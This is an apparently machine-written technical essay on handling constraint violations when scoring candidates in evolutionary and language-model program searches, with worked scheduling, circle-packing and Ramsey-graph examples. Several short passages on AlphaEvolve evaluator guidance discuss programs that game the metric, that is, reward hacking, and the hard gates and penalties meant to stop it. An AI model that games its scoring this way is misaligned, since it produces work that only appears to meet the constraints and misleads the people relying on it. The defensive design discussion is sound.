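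Simulated annealing accepts a step that lowers the score by L with probability e^(−L/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If the intermediate schedule completes the same amount of work but misses one deadline, L equals λ. At T = 10, the solver takes the step about one time in 7 when λ is 20, about one time in 22,000 when λ is 100, and practically never when λ is 1,000. *Linear and Quadratic Penalties for Cardinality Constraints in Unconstrained Binary Optimization* (2026) derives this exponential decline for the general case, where the step also changes the objective.

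These barriers may matter less for a language model, because it can rewrite many lines at once and move directly from one feasible program to another. But the first version of a new idea is often a broken program that needs a few more edits. If broken programs can never become parents, the search cannot make those edits one at a time.

Careful tuning of the weight doesn't guarantee success either. Aickelin (1999), in *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Optimisation Problems*, evolved weekly rosters for nurses at a British hospital. The standard algorithm failed whether the penalty weights were fixed or adapted to the population. Aickelin attributed the failure to epistasis, where the merit of one part of a solution depends on the other parts. For example, a shift pattern that suits one roster can leave a gap in another.

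### Rank and size

The harm a large weight does depends on how the search uses the scores. If the search picks parents by rank, two weights that give the same order have the same effect. Raising λ above 20 therefore changes nothing for the four schedules, because their order stays A, B, D, C. *Constrained evolutionary optimization*, a chapter on the theory of penalties, concludes that applying different penalty functions is equivalent to using different selection schemes.

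Other selection rules use the size of the scores. One old rule makes a candidate's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its score. Penalised scores can be negative, so assume that the system first subtracts the lowest score from all of them. This leaves C with no chance at either of these weights:

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection at λ = 25 | 41.7% | 39.6% | 18.8% |
| Chance of selection at λ = 1,000 | 38.5% | 30.9% | 30.5% |

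The order is the same in both rows, but the search picks B twice as often as D at the lower weight and picks the two about equally often at the higher weight.

A weight can also be large enough to rank a feasible candidate first but too small to make the solver likely to return it. In their 2026 theory, Alessandroni and colleagues assume a solver that returns each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly the solver favours good scores. With β = 1, a feasible candidate with a score of 70 ranks above 1,000 infeasible ones with penalised scores of 65, but the solver returns it only 13% of the time because there are so many others. Raising the weight so that the infeasible candidates score 58 increases this to 99.4% without changing any candidate's rank.

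When the prompt includes the scores, their size can also influence the language model. Scores of −999,910 and −999,960 give little indication that the first program is much better. This effect may be small in practice, since Jiang and colleagues found that hiding the scores from the model made little difference as long as the search still chose good programs to show it.

### Averages, units and counts

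Averaging scores can also weaken the penalty. Suppose the evaluator runs each scheduling program on 100 test weeks, subtracts 1,000 points for every missed deadline and averages the results. The first program earns 70 points every week and misses no deadlines. The second earns 85 points every week but misses one deadline in one week. The second program wins with an average of 85 − 1,000/100 = 75, because averaging reduces the 1,000-point penalty to 10 points. On 1,000 test weeks, a single missed deadline would lower the average by only 1 point.

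Averaging weakens a hard gate in the same way. If the second program gets a failure score of −1,000 for its bad week, its average is (99 × 85 − 1,000)/100 = 74.15, which still beats the first program's average. To keep the gate hard, the evaluator has to apply it after averaging and treat a program as infeasible if it breaks the rule in any week.

Adding up violations in different units also distorts the ranking. Suppose the workshop limits overtime too, and v is the number of minutes of excess overtime plus the number of days by which orders are late. A schedule with half an hour of excess overtime adds 30 to v, while a schedule with an order ten days late adds only 10. If the designer measures overtime in hours instead, the half hour adds 0.5 and the ranking reverses, even though the schedules are the same.

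Dividing each violation by a natural scale, such as its permitted limit, keeps the choice of units from affecting the penalty. If the limits are 600 minutes of overtime and 20 days to fill an order, exceeding them by 30 minutes and 10 days gives scaled violations of 30/600 = 0.05 and 10/20 = 0.5. The designer still has to choose the scales, and a limit of zero, like the permitted overlap in a packing, can't be used as one. Rescaling also doesn't determine which rule matters more. The penalty function formula given by Huang and colleagues allows a separate weight for each constraint, so the designer can account for importance but has more numbers to choose.

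Counting broken rules avoids units, but it ignores how badly each rule is broken. In a packing, an overlap of 10⁻¹², which is probably a rounding error, would count as much as one circle lying wholly inside another. A packing with three such tiny overlaps would rank below a packing with one circle inside another, although shrinking every circle very slightly would fix the first. The method of Chehouri and colleagues produces the same order, since it compares the number of broken rules first and uses the total amount only to break ties.

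A count does have one advantage. Its smallest value above zero is 1, so v_min never makes the sufficient weight explode.

### Squared and absolute penalties

When v measures violations on a continuous scale, they can be arbitrarily small. The sufficient bound then divides by a number that can approach zero, so it gives no finite weight. A finite weight may still work, because a tiny violation usually brings only a tiny gain. This depends on whether the penalty shrinks faster than the gain as the violation gets smaller.

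A single circle of radius x fits its box if x is at most 1, and the objective is to maximise x. With v = max(0, x − 1), the penalised score of an oversized circle is x − λ(x − 1), which falls as x grows if λ is greater than 1. At λ = 2 the best radius is exactly 1, and raising the weight further doesn't change it.

With the square of the excess, the score is x − λ(x − 1)², and its highest point is at

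x = 1 + 1/(2λ)

The best circle has a radius of 1.05 at λ = 10 and 1.0005 at λ = 1,000, and it is too big at every finite weight. A breach of 0.001 adds 0.001 points, but the penalty subtracts only 0.000001λ, so a small enough breach always raises the total score.

Zhou and Lange (2011), in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, state that squared penalties recover the constrained solution only in the limit as the weight goes to infinity, while absolute-value penalties recover it at a finite weight and are therefore called *exact*. Courant's penalty for the free edge of the membrane was squared, so the clamped rim appeared only as γ went to infinity.

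The weight of an exact penalty has to exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier. A constraint's multiplier is how fast the best attainable objective improves as the constraint loosens. In the circle example, an extra 0.01 of room allows an extra 0.01 of radius, so the multiplier is 1 and any weight above 1 works.

The version of the theorem for convex problems, restated for maximisation, requires a concave objective, which has no separate peaks. Equality constraints must be linear, and inequality constraints must be convex functions, so a straight line between two feasible points stays feasible. Slater's condition must also hold, meaning that some feasible point satisfies the inequalities strictly. Without convexity, Zhou and Lange's result requires twice-differentiable functions and a condition on their curvature, and it guarantees only that the constrained solution is a local optimum of the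 penalised score.

A small example shows why Slater's condition matters. Suppose we maximise x subject to x² ≤ 0, which only x = 0 satisfies. The problem is smooth and convex, but Slater's condition fails because no point satisfies the constraint strictly. The violation is x², so the penalised score x − λx² peaks at x = 1/(2λ), which never reaches 0 however large λ is. The absolute-value penalty therefore behaves like a squared one here. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) shows more generally that when the absolute-value penalty is not exact, its solutions lead to an optimum where a condition of this kind fails.

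*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) calls squared penalties the simplest and most widely used. They are popular partly because they are smooth, while an absolute-value penalty has a sharp corner at the edge of the feasible region, which disrupts methods that follow slopes. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) discusses a compromise that rounds off the corner. A finite weight then gives a solution that breaks the constraints by no more than a small tolerance.

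A small tolerance doesn't help when the evaluator allows none. The circle-packing system described earlier would reject a radius of 1.0005 just as it would reject a radius of 2. Program searches also gain little from smoothness at the corner, because they compare scores and don't compute slopes. For them, the plain sum of excesses is usually a better choice than the sum of squares, unless the candidate program itself runs a slope-following method.

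### What carries over to programs

A space of programs meets almost none of the conditions for exactness. Convexity doesn't apply because it is defined using the points on the line between two candidates, and there is no program halfway between two programs. Derivatives don't apply either, since they measure the effect of ever smaller changes and an edit to a program can't be smaller than one character.

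The objects that programs build sometimes come closer to meeting the theory's assumptions. In circle packing, the centres are lists of numbers, and overlap changes smoothly as they move. But packing isn't convex either. Swapping two circles that sit side by side in a box gives a second legal arrangement, while the arrangement halfway between the two puts both circles on the same spot. The theory then guarantees a local optimum at best.

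The sufficient bound does not require smoothness or convexity when the set of candidates is finite. There are finitely many programs below a given length, and a deterministic evaluator assigns each of them one f and one v. If those values are finite and at least one program is feasible, then f_max exists, v_min is greater than zero, and some finite weight ranks a feasible program first. This holds whether violations are measured as absolute values, squares or counts.

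Integer programming, where the variables are whole numbers, has closely related results. In their review *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cover methods that combine a penalty with a multiplier term. They explain that the penalty parameter need not go to infinity when the candidates form a finite discrete set. One of their theorems applies to infinite sets of whole-number solutions with a squared penalty, provided that every nonzero violation is at least some fixed positive amount. *Exact augmented Lagrangian duality for mixed integer convex optimization* (2022) credits Boland and Eberhard with a proof that a finite parameter suffices for bounded integer problems with linear objectives and constraints.

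Even when a finite weight is enough to restore the legal answer, it can be too large to use. If the circle's radius must be a multiple of 0.1, the smallest illegal radius is 1.1. It gains 0.1 but incurs a squared penalty of 0.01λ, so any weight above 10 restores the legal answer. In standard computer arithmetic, the steps just above 1 are only about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ wide, so by the same calculation the weight must exceed 4.5 × 10¹⁵. With penalties of that size, rounding error would obscure the objective.

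The guarantee also covers every program the search could write, not just the ones it has written. The exact threshold for the programs in the database is easy to compute. It is the largest value of (f − f*)/v among the infeasible programs, which is 20 for the four schedules. But f* is then only the best feasible value so far, and the next program may raise the threshold. A schedule worth 200 points with two missed deadlines would beat A at any weight below 65.

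## Methods for setting the weight or doing without one

The smallest weight that ranks a feasible program first depends on programs the search has not yet generated, so designers cannot calculate it beforehand. Instead, they either use a procedure to adjust the weight or compare candidates by a rule without one. Most of these methods come from evolutionary computation, where researchers tested them on lists of numbers rather than programs.

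### Fixed and rising weights

With a static weight, the designer picks λ before the run and keeps it fixed. Finding a good value usually takes several full runs of the search. In *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, Deb (1998) measured the effect of a bad value on a standard engineering problem, which is to minimise the cost of a welded beam by choosing four dimensions subject to five constraints. Deb used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the better candidates, and ran it 50 times at each of several weights.

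Thirteen runs at a weight of 1 never found a feasible design, and only three came within 10% of the lowest known cost. At larger weights, all 50 runs found feasible designs, but most of these cost over 50% more than the best known design. According to Deb, the first feasible design has such an advantage over infeasible ones that its copies soon fill the population, and the search settles near it.

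*A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) describes static penalties that use a different coefficient for each level of violation. The designer can then penalize large violations much more heavily than small ones. But with five constraints and four levels for each, the designer has to set 20 coefficients and decide where each level starts.

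A scheduled weight starts low and rises with the number of generations t. If λ = t/2 in the workshop example, schedule C leads for the first two generations, B leads from the third to the 39th, and A leads from the 41st. The search can therefore explore valuable but illegal schedules early and has to settle on legal ones later. In annealing penalties, the weight similarly rises as a temperature setting falls. Classical optimisers raise the weight in stages and start each stage from the solution to the previous one.

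The difficulty is choosing how fast to raise λ. If it rises too quickly, the search has the same problems as with a static weight that is too large, and if it rises too slowly, the run ends with an infeasible answer ranked first. Rahimi and colleagues note that good schedules are hard to derive, and that some runs converge on an infeasible answer or on a feasible one far from the best.

A program search that changes λ also has to store f and v separately and rescore its old programs. Otherwise, a program from generation 3 would keep that generation's mild penalty and outrank better, later programs.

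### Weights that follow the share of feasible candidates

An adaptive weight depends on how the search is going. In a simple version, the search measures the share of feasible candidates every few generations, then raises λ if that share is below a target and lowers it if above.

One of the four schedules, or 25%, is feasible. Suppose the target share is 50%, λ starts at 5, and the rule doubles λ whenever the feasible share is too low. If the share stays at 25%, the third doubling takes λ to 40, and A moves ahead of B. The search then builds on A and probably finds more feasible schedules, so λ falls again and schedules like B return. This keeps the search near the border between feasible and infeasible candidates, where the best answer often is. In one of Deb's test problems, the best solution is exactly at the limit of all six constraints.

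The designer now has to choose a target, a step size and a checking interval instead of the weight λ. One self-adaptive method that Rahimi and colleagues review has four extra parameters. If the search finds no feasible candidates, λ grows without limit and the objective eventually stops mattering.

In program search, the share of feasible candidates can also be low for reasons that λ can't affect. If most programs fail to compile, the rule keeps raising the penalty for a missed deadline, which does nothing to make programs compile. It would be safer to calculate the share only over programs that ran and returned an output.

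### The augmented Lagrangian

A squared penalty on its own left the circle in the previous section slightly too big at every finite weight. The augmented Lagrangian, which Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell proposed in 1969, removes this error by adding a linear term whose coefficient the method learns. For a rule that some quantity h must equal zero, the search maximises

f − μh − (ρ/2)h²

where ρ is an ordinary penalty weight and μ is an estimate of the Lagrange multiplier. When the search has found the maximum, it updates the estimate:

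μ ← μ + ρh

It then maximises the new score, starting from the last solution. For a rule that g must not exceed zero, the update is μ ← max(0, μ + ρg), which keeps the multiplier from going negative. The score has the same form with g in place of h, except that a constant replaces the two penalty terms when μ + ρg is below zero.

For the circle, f is the radius x and g is x − 1. With ρ = 20 and μ starting at 0, the first maximum is at x = 1.05, so the update gives μ = 0 + 20 × 0.05 = 1. The new score is x − (x − 1) − 10(x − 1)², which peaks at exactly x = 1. One update is enough here because f and g are straight lines, but most problems take several.

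The arithmetic also works when v is a count of missed deadlines. With ρ = 10 and μ = 0, each schedule scores f − 5v², so B leads with 85 points. B misses one deadline, so μ rises to 10. B still leads, 75 to 70, so μ rises to 20. B then drops to 65 and A leads. A misses no deadlines, so μ stops changing. Because a count is never negative, μ can never fall, and the method is in effect a rising penalty schedule that stops when the leading candidate is feasible.

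The main drawback is that the search should come close to the maximum before each update, since an unfinished search gives a misleading h. This is practical when one maximisation takes a second, but in program search it could mean a full run for every update. Researchers in reinforcement learning use similar updates while a policy is still training.

### Feasibility rules

Deb proposed a way to avoid the weight altogether. The algorithm draws two candidates at random, keeps the better one as a parent, and repeats until it has enough parents. Three rules decide which candidate is better:

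1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Between two feasible candidates, the better objective wins.
3. Between two infeasible candidates, the smaller violation wins.

No rule trades the objective f against the constraint violation v, so no weight is needed to convert between them. The evaluator can also skip computing f for infeasible candidates, which saves time when f is slow to compute.

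Among the four schedules, A ranks first and C last. B and D tie because each misses one deadline and the rules don't count B's lead in completed work. Such ties are rare when v is continuous, as in most of Deb's test problems, but common when v is a count of missed deadlines or failed tests.

The rules do need a little tuning. With several constraints, the designer has to scale the violations, as Deb did. Feasible candidates also quickly crowd out the rest, so the algorithm needed help to keep the population varied. Most of the tests used niching, in which two feasible candidates compete only if they are within a set distance of each other.

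### Comparison with a tolerance

Takahama and Sakai's ε-comparison relaxes the feasibility rules with a tolerance ε. If both candidates have violations of at most ε, or if their violations are equal, the candidate with the better objective value wins. Otherwise, the one with the smaller violation wins. The tolerance usually starts high and shrinks to zero during the run, so the final comparisons are strict.

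| Rule | Order of the four schedules |
|---|---|
| Feasibility rules | A, then B and D tied, then C |
| ε below 1 | A, B, D, C |
| ε from 1 to just below 5 | B, A, D, C |
| ε of 5 or more | C, B, A, D |

As ε shrinks from 5 to 0, the top-ranked candidate changes from C to B and then to A, as it does when a penalty weight rises. But ε is measured in missed deadlines, and a workshop manager can judge how many of those to tolerate more easily than how many penalty points each should carry. Even at ε = 0, the method ranks B and D differently because it breaks ties using the objective.

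The designer still has to choose the starting tolerance and how fast it shrinks. Within the tolerance, the size of a violation doesn't matter, which is why C ranks first at ε = 5.

### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao's ranking method sorts the population by comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. If both neighbours are feasible, it compares them by the objective. If at least one is infeasible, it compares them by the objective alone with a set probability P, and by the violation alone otherwise. It repeats passes through the list until a full pass makes no swaps or it has made as many passes as there are candidates.

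Runarsson and Yao set P to 0.45. B then beats A in 45% of their direct comparisons, so it sometimes ranks first but usually doesn't. D can never overtake B, because D has less work and the same number of missed deadlines. If P were 0, the violation would decide every comparison involving an infeasible candidate, and if P were 1, the constraint would have no effect. A value just below one half favours feasible candidates overall but lets some infeasible ones with good objectives survive.

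The method needs a population to sort and a selection rule that uses ranks. Because the ranking is partly random, the best feasible candidate can rank low in any generation, so the search should save a separate copy of it.

### Violation as a second objective

Another option is to treat f and v as separate objectives, maximising f and minimising v. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. A and B both dominate D. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each gain in work comes with more missed deadlines. The search therefore keeps all three and drops D, without anyone having to choose a weight for missed deadlines.

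However, any schedule with more work than C also survives, no matter how many deadlines it misses. Much of the search can go to such candidates unless the designer limits v or reserves only part of the population for them. Rahimi and colleagues describe an algorithm that does the latter by retaining a proportion of infeasible candidates.

### Repair

A repair method changes an infeasible candidate into a nearby feasible one before scoring it. In the workshop, it might move B's late order to an earlier slot. If this makes no other order late and lowers the score by 8 points, the result is a legal schedule worth 82 points, which beats A.

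Repair needs a fast procedure written for each problem. The lecture notes *Constraint Satisfaction Methods* (Tauritz, 2024) recommend repair when an efficient procedure is available and the search is certain to be able to reach the best solution from where it starts. The second condition can fail because the search never keeps an infeasible candidate, so a single mutation may have to jump across an entire infeasible region. Repairing a program is often much harder than repairing its output, though a language model can attempt it.

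### Experiments on numerical problems

Runarsson and Yao tested stochastic ranking on 13 benchmark problems, using an evolution strategy. They found that a suitable ranking significantly improved the search without specialised operators for producing new candidates. *Constrained evolutionary optimization* attributes this to the method adding few local optima to those of the objective. Wang et al. (2007), in *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, later tested a method that changes how it compares candidates depending on whether none, some or all of the population is feasible. It matched or beat stochastic ranking on 13 benchmark functions.

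Deb tested the feasibility rules on nine problems, running each 50 times. On one with ten variables and a best possible value of 24.306, the median run reached 24.409. The best earlier method, a static penalty with several levels, had a median of 29.258 after a similar number of evaluations. On the welded beam, where static weights had done badly, all 50 runs of Deb's best version finished within 0.1% of the lowest known cost.

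The feasibility rules were only partly responsible for the better results on the beam, because Deb also changed how designs were encoded. The static-weight runs had encoded each design as a string of bits. The successful version stored the dimensions as ordinary numbers and recombined them with an operator that can keep children close to their parents. When Deb used the rules with the original bit strings, no run came within 50% of the lowest known cost, whereas three runs with a static weight of 1 had come within 10%.

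Deb's explanation is that cutting and joining the bit strings of two feasible designs may not produce a feasible child. This is a concern when applying the result to programs, because splicing two working programs together often produces a broken one.

Huang and colleagues compared several methods on 22 problems from a 2006 competition, with 25 runs per problem and up to 500,000 evaluations per run. They used differential evolution, which creates a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two lists of numbers to a third list. A run succeeded if it found a feasible answer within 0.0001 of the best known value. The averages below count each problem equally.

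| Method | Problems solved in all 25 runs | Average success rate | Average evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility rules | 19 | 93.6% | 95,646 |
| ε-comparison | 17 | 93.5% | 124,822 |
| ε-comparison, preserving good feasible candidates | 19 | 99.5% | 122,224 |
| The same, with repair | 22 | 100% | 79,660 |
| Huang and colleagues' own method | 22 | 100% | 64,501 |

The feasibility rules and the plain ε-comparison had almost the same average but failed on different problems. On problem G13, the rules succeeded in 40% of runs and the ε-comparison in all of them. On G08, the rules succeeded in every run, after about 1,100 evaluations on average, while the ε-comparison succeeded in 24% of runs and needed about 106,000 evaluations.

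On nine of the 22 problems, the ε-comparison needed between 94,000 and 106,000 evaluations. This range is narrow for such different problems, which suggests that the runs could not finish until the tolerance had shrunk. A program search limited to a few thousand evaluations could not use a schedule that long.

Preserving good feasible candidates raised the success rate by six percentage points, and it doesn't require candidates to be numeric. The repair step cut the average number of evaluations by about a third, but it calculates how the constraints change as each variable moves, so it can't work directly on program text. Huang and colleagues' method sorts the differences in f and in v into bands and combines the band numbers. It did best, but it requires an estimate of how the range of f compares with the range of v, and a setting that shrinks during the run.

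Unlike the two comparisons above, *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*, by Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues (2018), included a plain fixed penalty under the same conditions as the other methods. The team ran differential evolution 30 times on each of 14 problems whose objective or constraints change during the run. The fixed penalty, with a weight of 2.5, had the largest average error on most of the problems. On one, its error was 1.955, compared with 0.141 for the feasibility rules, 0.158 for the ε-comparison and 0.162 for stochastic ranking.

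That result is weaker evidence about penalties in general than it seems. Ameca-Alducin and colleagues tried only one weight, and whenever the leading candidate was infeasible, their error measure used the worst candidate in the population instead. This raises the measured error of a method that lets infeasible candidates lead for a while. The fixed penalty came within 0.0001 of the best value about as often as the feasibility rules did.

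Stochastic ranking was fast but unreliable. On one problem it reached the best value in 145 evaluations on average, compared with 340 for the feasibility rules, but it reached that value in only 17% of the periods between changes, compared with 26% for the rules. On another problem it never reached the best value, while the rules reached it 74% of the time.

### When the feasible regions are separate

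The main objection to ranking feasible candidates first is that the search can get stuck in the wrong feasible region. Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the goal is to maximize the number. Only 0 to 2 and 8 to 10 are feasible, and v is the distance to the nearest feasible number. A search that starts at 2 and moves one step at a time has to cross five infeasible numbers to reach the better region.

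Under the feasibility rules, the search never leaves 2, because 2 is feasible and 3 isn't. With the ε-comparison and a tolerance of at least 3, it can cross directly to 8. With a tolerance of 2, it gets as far as 4 and returns to 2 as the tolerance shrinks. A penalty weight below 1 also works, since each step adds 1 to the objective and at most 1 to the violation. If the search compares each new number with the current one by the random rule of stochastic ranking, with P = 0.45, it takes about 46 steps on average to reach 8. The time grows quickly with the width of the gap, and would be about 600 steps if there were 19 infeasible numbers between the regions.

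Deb expected a population to avoid this trap. Each feasible region attracts the candidates nearest to it, and once several regions have members, the objective directs the search to the best one. In the example, a second candidate that starts at 6 moves to 8 and then to 10. The argument holds if the initial population is spread widely enough to reach the right region. When feasible candidates are so rare that the search finds only one region, its members beat every infeasible candidate, including those moving toward a better region.

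The experiments suggest that the trap exists but isn't the usual outcome. On G13 and another problem, G17, the feasibility rules found a feasible answer in every run but the best known value in only 40% and 32% of runs, while the ε-comparison found that value in 100% and 96%. A trap would produce this pattern, although Huang and colleagues don't establish that separate feasible regions caused it. On most of their other problems, the feasibility rules did at least as well as the ε-comparison. Ameca-Alducin and colleagues included some problems with two or three separate feasible regions, and the two methods had similar errors on nearly all of them.

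A language model that rewrites a whole function might jump the gap, just as a single step of six would take the search from 2 to 8 under Deb's rules. For designs that need several rounds of debugging, a program search can apply these rules only to its final answer and reserve some parent slots for infeasible programs with small violations and good objective values.

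## What current language-model program searches do with infeasible candidates

Searches that use language models to write programs mostly use simpler scoring than ε-comparison or stochastic ranking. They give some failures one flat score and others a graded score. Their designers disagree about which failures should get a graded score, and Google's documentation gives conflicting advice.

### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

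Users of AlphaEvolve write their own evaluators, so they have to decide how to score candidates that fail. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends three tiers of tests:

1. Validation checks whether the code can run and whether it should. It covers syntax, compilation and security.
2. Verification tests whether the program behaves correctly and meets the constraints.
3. Evaluation measures performance, such as speed or cost.

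AlphaEvolve ignores programs that fail validation, which get a flat score such as −10,000 or −100,000. For verification, the evaluator returns the number or percentage of tests passed, so a program that passes four tests out of five ranks above one that passes none. Even for "hard system constraints", Google Cloud recommends soft penalties that depend on how close the candidate is to being feasible.

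Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends keeping correctness as a hard gate, outside the reward. A wrong or infeasible candidate gets a failure score "regardless of how fast or cheap it is", which Google Cloud calls the main defence against programs that game the metric. However, the next item on the same list suggests treating one objective as a constraint and penalising candidates that break it.

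Google Cloud's advice on tiers is also inconsistent. For verification, it recommends partial credit but also describes a score of −10,000 as an effective penalty against reward hacking. AlphaEvolve ignores programs that get this score for failing validation. If it also ignores programs that get it for reward hacking, the penalty works as a hard constraint. Google Cloud doesn't support either approach with an experiment.

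### Whether the three tiers resolve the conflict

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* comes closest to combining the two. If a program fails validation, the evaluator gives it a penalty such as −10¹² and skips the remaining tests to save computing time. Otherwise, the penalty depends on how many functional tests the program passes. The evaluator measures performance only if the program is correct.

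Under this design, speed does not raise a wrong program's score, but the search can still distinguish a nearly correct program from one that is far from correct. Deb's rules similarly rank feasible candidates by their objective and infeasible ones by their violation. The conflict largely disappears if "failure score" means any score too low to beat a correct program, rather than a single fixed number.

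The design works only if every failing program scores below every correct one, and Google Cloud doesn't state that condition. Its suggested score for a task that minimises delay is the negative of the delay in milliseconds. A correct program that takes 120 milliseconds would then score −120, below a failing program that scores 0.8 for passing four tests out of five. If the evaluator stops every program at 1,000 milliseconds, subtracting 2,000 from the score of each failing program would put it below every correct one.

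The tiers are less suitable when a working program slightly breaks a constraint. In the workshop example, schedule B completes 90 points of work and schedule D completes 40, and each misses one deadline. An evaluator that measures the objective only for feasible candidates ranks them as tied. It has to measure the objective for infeasible candidates too to tell them apart.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* considers this kind of score, which subtracts a weighted penalty from the objective. It warns that the search may get a higher total by ignoring the constraint, as it would with schedule C at a low weight. It recommends raising the weight substantially and, if the problem persists, adding a sentence to the problem description saying that solutions violating the constraint are invalid whatever their score.

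That sentence may change what the model writes, but it doesn't change how the evaluator ranks the result. A program that violates the constraint still keeps its high score and can become a parent. Raising the penalty weight does change the ranking, but the designer has to guess how high is enough.

### The tie-breaker rule

A rule in Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* removes much of the guesswork, although Google Cloud presents it for a different problem. Suppose a program plays a tournament and its objective is the number of matches it wins. Many programs win the same number, so the search can't tell which of them came close to winning another. Google Cloud recommends adding the share of points scored as a secondary signal:

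score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)

The weight w has to be below 1. With w = 0.9, a program that wins three matches scores at most 3.9, so it can't rank above a program that wins four. With w = 2, the search would favour programs that run up points and lose matches. For example, a program with three wins and 90% of the points would score 4.8, while one with four wins and 20% of the points would score 4.4.

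The same rule works for the workshop if deadlines take the place of matches and completed work takes the place of points. The orders are worth 120 points in total, so the score could be −v + 0.9 × f/120:

| Schedule | Missed deadlines v | Work f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70 | 0.53 |
| B | 1 | 90 | −0.33 |
| D | 1 | 40 | −0.70 |
| C | 5 | 95 | −4.29 |

Multiplying every score by 120/0.9 gives f − 133v, the penalised score with a weight of about 133. The tie-breaker rule is therefore a way to choose a weight that ranks every feasible candidate above every infeasible one. It requires only an upper limit on the objective and the size of the smallest violation. As with any large weight, B can never rank above A.

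Users can also treat the violation as a second objective instead of combining it with the score. Google Cloud allows an evaluator to return several named scores, and the database keeps the best program on each score and any program that no other program dominates. Google Cloud advises using at most five scores, because with too many, almost every program is unbeaten on something.

### Ramsey numbers

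A mathematical search from 2026 combines a hard gate with a small graded bonus. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every graph with n vertices contains either r vertices all joined to one another or s vertices with no edges between them. For example, R(3, 3) is 6, so any group of six people includes either three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Most larger Ramsey numbers are unknown. A graph with n vertices and neither pattern proves that the number is at least n + 1.

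Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for such graphs and improved nine lower bounds. The largest gain was for R(4, 19), from 213 to 219. Each candidate program returns a main graph and, optionally, a larger "prospect" graph that may still contain forbidden patterns. The evaluator scores them as follows:

- If the main graph contains a forbidden pattern, the program scores −1.
- Otherwise it scores one point per vertex of the main graph. The evaluator doubles this if the graph equals the previous record and quadruples it if the graph is larger.
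- A prospect graph with more vertices than the main graph adds ½ × max(0, 1 − violations/expected violations).

The expected violations are the average number of forbidden patterns in a random graph of the same size, where each pair of vertices has an even chance of being joined. A prospect graph with 20% of that number adds ½ × 0.8 = 0.4. For R(4, 19), where the previous record was a graph with 212 vertices, the scores would look like this:

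| Main graph | Prospect graph | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 vertices, valid | none | 200 |
| 200 vertices, valid | 20% of expected violations | 200.4 |
| 201 vertices, valid | none | 201 |
| 212 vertices, valid | none | 424 |
| 213 vertices, valid | none | 852 |
| 213 vertices, one violation | any | −1 |

The bonus only affects the ranking of programs whose main graphs have the same number of vertices, because one more real vertex adds at least 1 and the bonus adds at most ½. This is Google's tie-breaker rule with w = ½. The doubling and quadrupling don't change the order of the main graphs either, but they make record-breaking programs stand out if the search uses the size of the scores to pick parents.

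A near-miss therefore helps only if the program returns it as a prospect graph. A graph with 213 vertices and one violation scores −1 as the main graph, but as a prospect graph it adds almost half a point to the score of a smaller valid main graph. This lets the search reward near-misses without any risk of reporting them as solutions.

The bonus barely separates candidates near the end of the search. A random graph with 138 vertices has about 226,000 forbidden patterns for R(4, 13), nearly all of them groups of four joined vertices. A prospect graph with 100 violations earns 0.4998 and one with a single violation earns 0.499998. The better graph scores higher, but a difference of 0.0002 would hardly affect a selection rule based on the size of the scores. Google Cloud warns that a language model may not distinguish scores this close in its prompt and recommends rescaling them.

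As in the "happy ending" problem, a near-miss doesn't show that a valid answer of that size exists. For R(3, 3), a random graph with six vertices has five violations on average, and the minimum is two. A graph made of two groups of three vertices, with every edge between the groups and none inside them, reaches that minimum and would earn a bonus of 0.3.

### Starting from an empty graph

The starting program returns an empty graph, which is valid, so the population has a feasible member from the beginning. A graph with fewer than r vertices can't contain r joined vertices, and one with fewer than s vertices can't contain the other pattern. Almost any working program can therefore find a small valid graph, and each additional vertex raises the score.

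Nagda and colleagues made graph size the objective, which they contrast with earlier work that looked for graphs of one particular size. Their approach replaced a single very hard constraint with a series of constraints that start out trivial and gradually get harder. If the search had accepted only graphs of a record size and given every failure the same score, every early program would have scored −1, and the search would have had no basis for preferring one to another.

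This solution depends on the problem having small feasible versions. A valid graph with 50 vertices is a partial answer to the 138-vertex question, and programs can often extend it by adding vertices. A workshop could similarly schedule one order and then add the others, but a scheduling program that has to handle a fixed set of orders has no such easy starting point.

Nagda and colleagues don't report any runs without the prospect bonus, so it isn't clear how much the bonus contributed. The search avoids an early plateau because of the empty start. The bonus would matter mostly later, when many programs are stuck at the same size.

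### Penalties inside the evolved programs

The −1 for an invalid main graph applies only to the finished output. While they run, the candidate programs use penalties of their own to compare thousands of invalid graphs. The best program for R(3, 13) changes one edge at a time and tries to reduce

λ₁ × (number of joined triples) + λ₂ × (number of independent sets of 13)

where an independent set is a group of vertices with no edges between them. If joined triples dominate, the program raises λ₁ so that the search concentrates on removing them. The program for R(3, 11) also adjusts both weights as it runs, according to the ratio of the two kinds of violation.

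Other programs use fixed weights. The one for R(3, 6) weights a joined triple 100 times as heavily as an independent set of six, and the one for R(3, 17) uses weights of 100 and 10. Several programs for smaller cases add the two counts. The program for R(3, 16) penalises the amount by which the largest independent set exceeds 15, which is the max(0, g) form of violation described earlier.

Choosing these weights is less risky than choosing λ in f − λv. Each inner search keeps the number of vertices fixed, so an invalid graph can't offset its violations with a better objective value. If the program adds up weighted counts, the total is zero for a valid graph and positive for an invalid one, for any positive weights. Bad weights can slow the search or trap it, but they can't make an invalid graph score better than a valid one.

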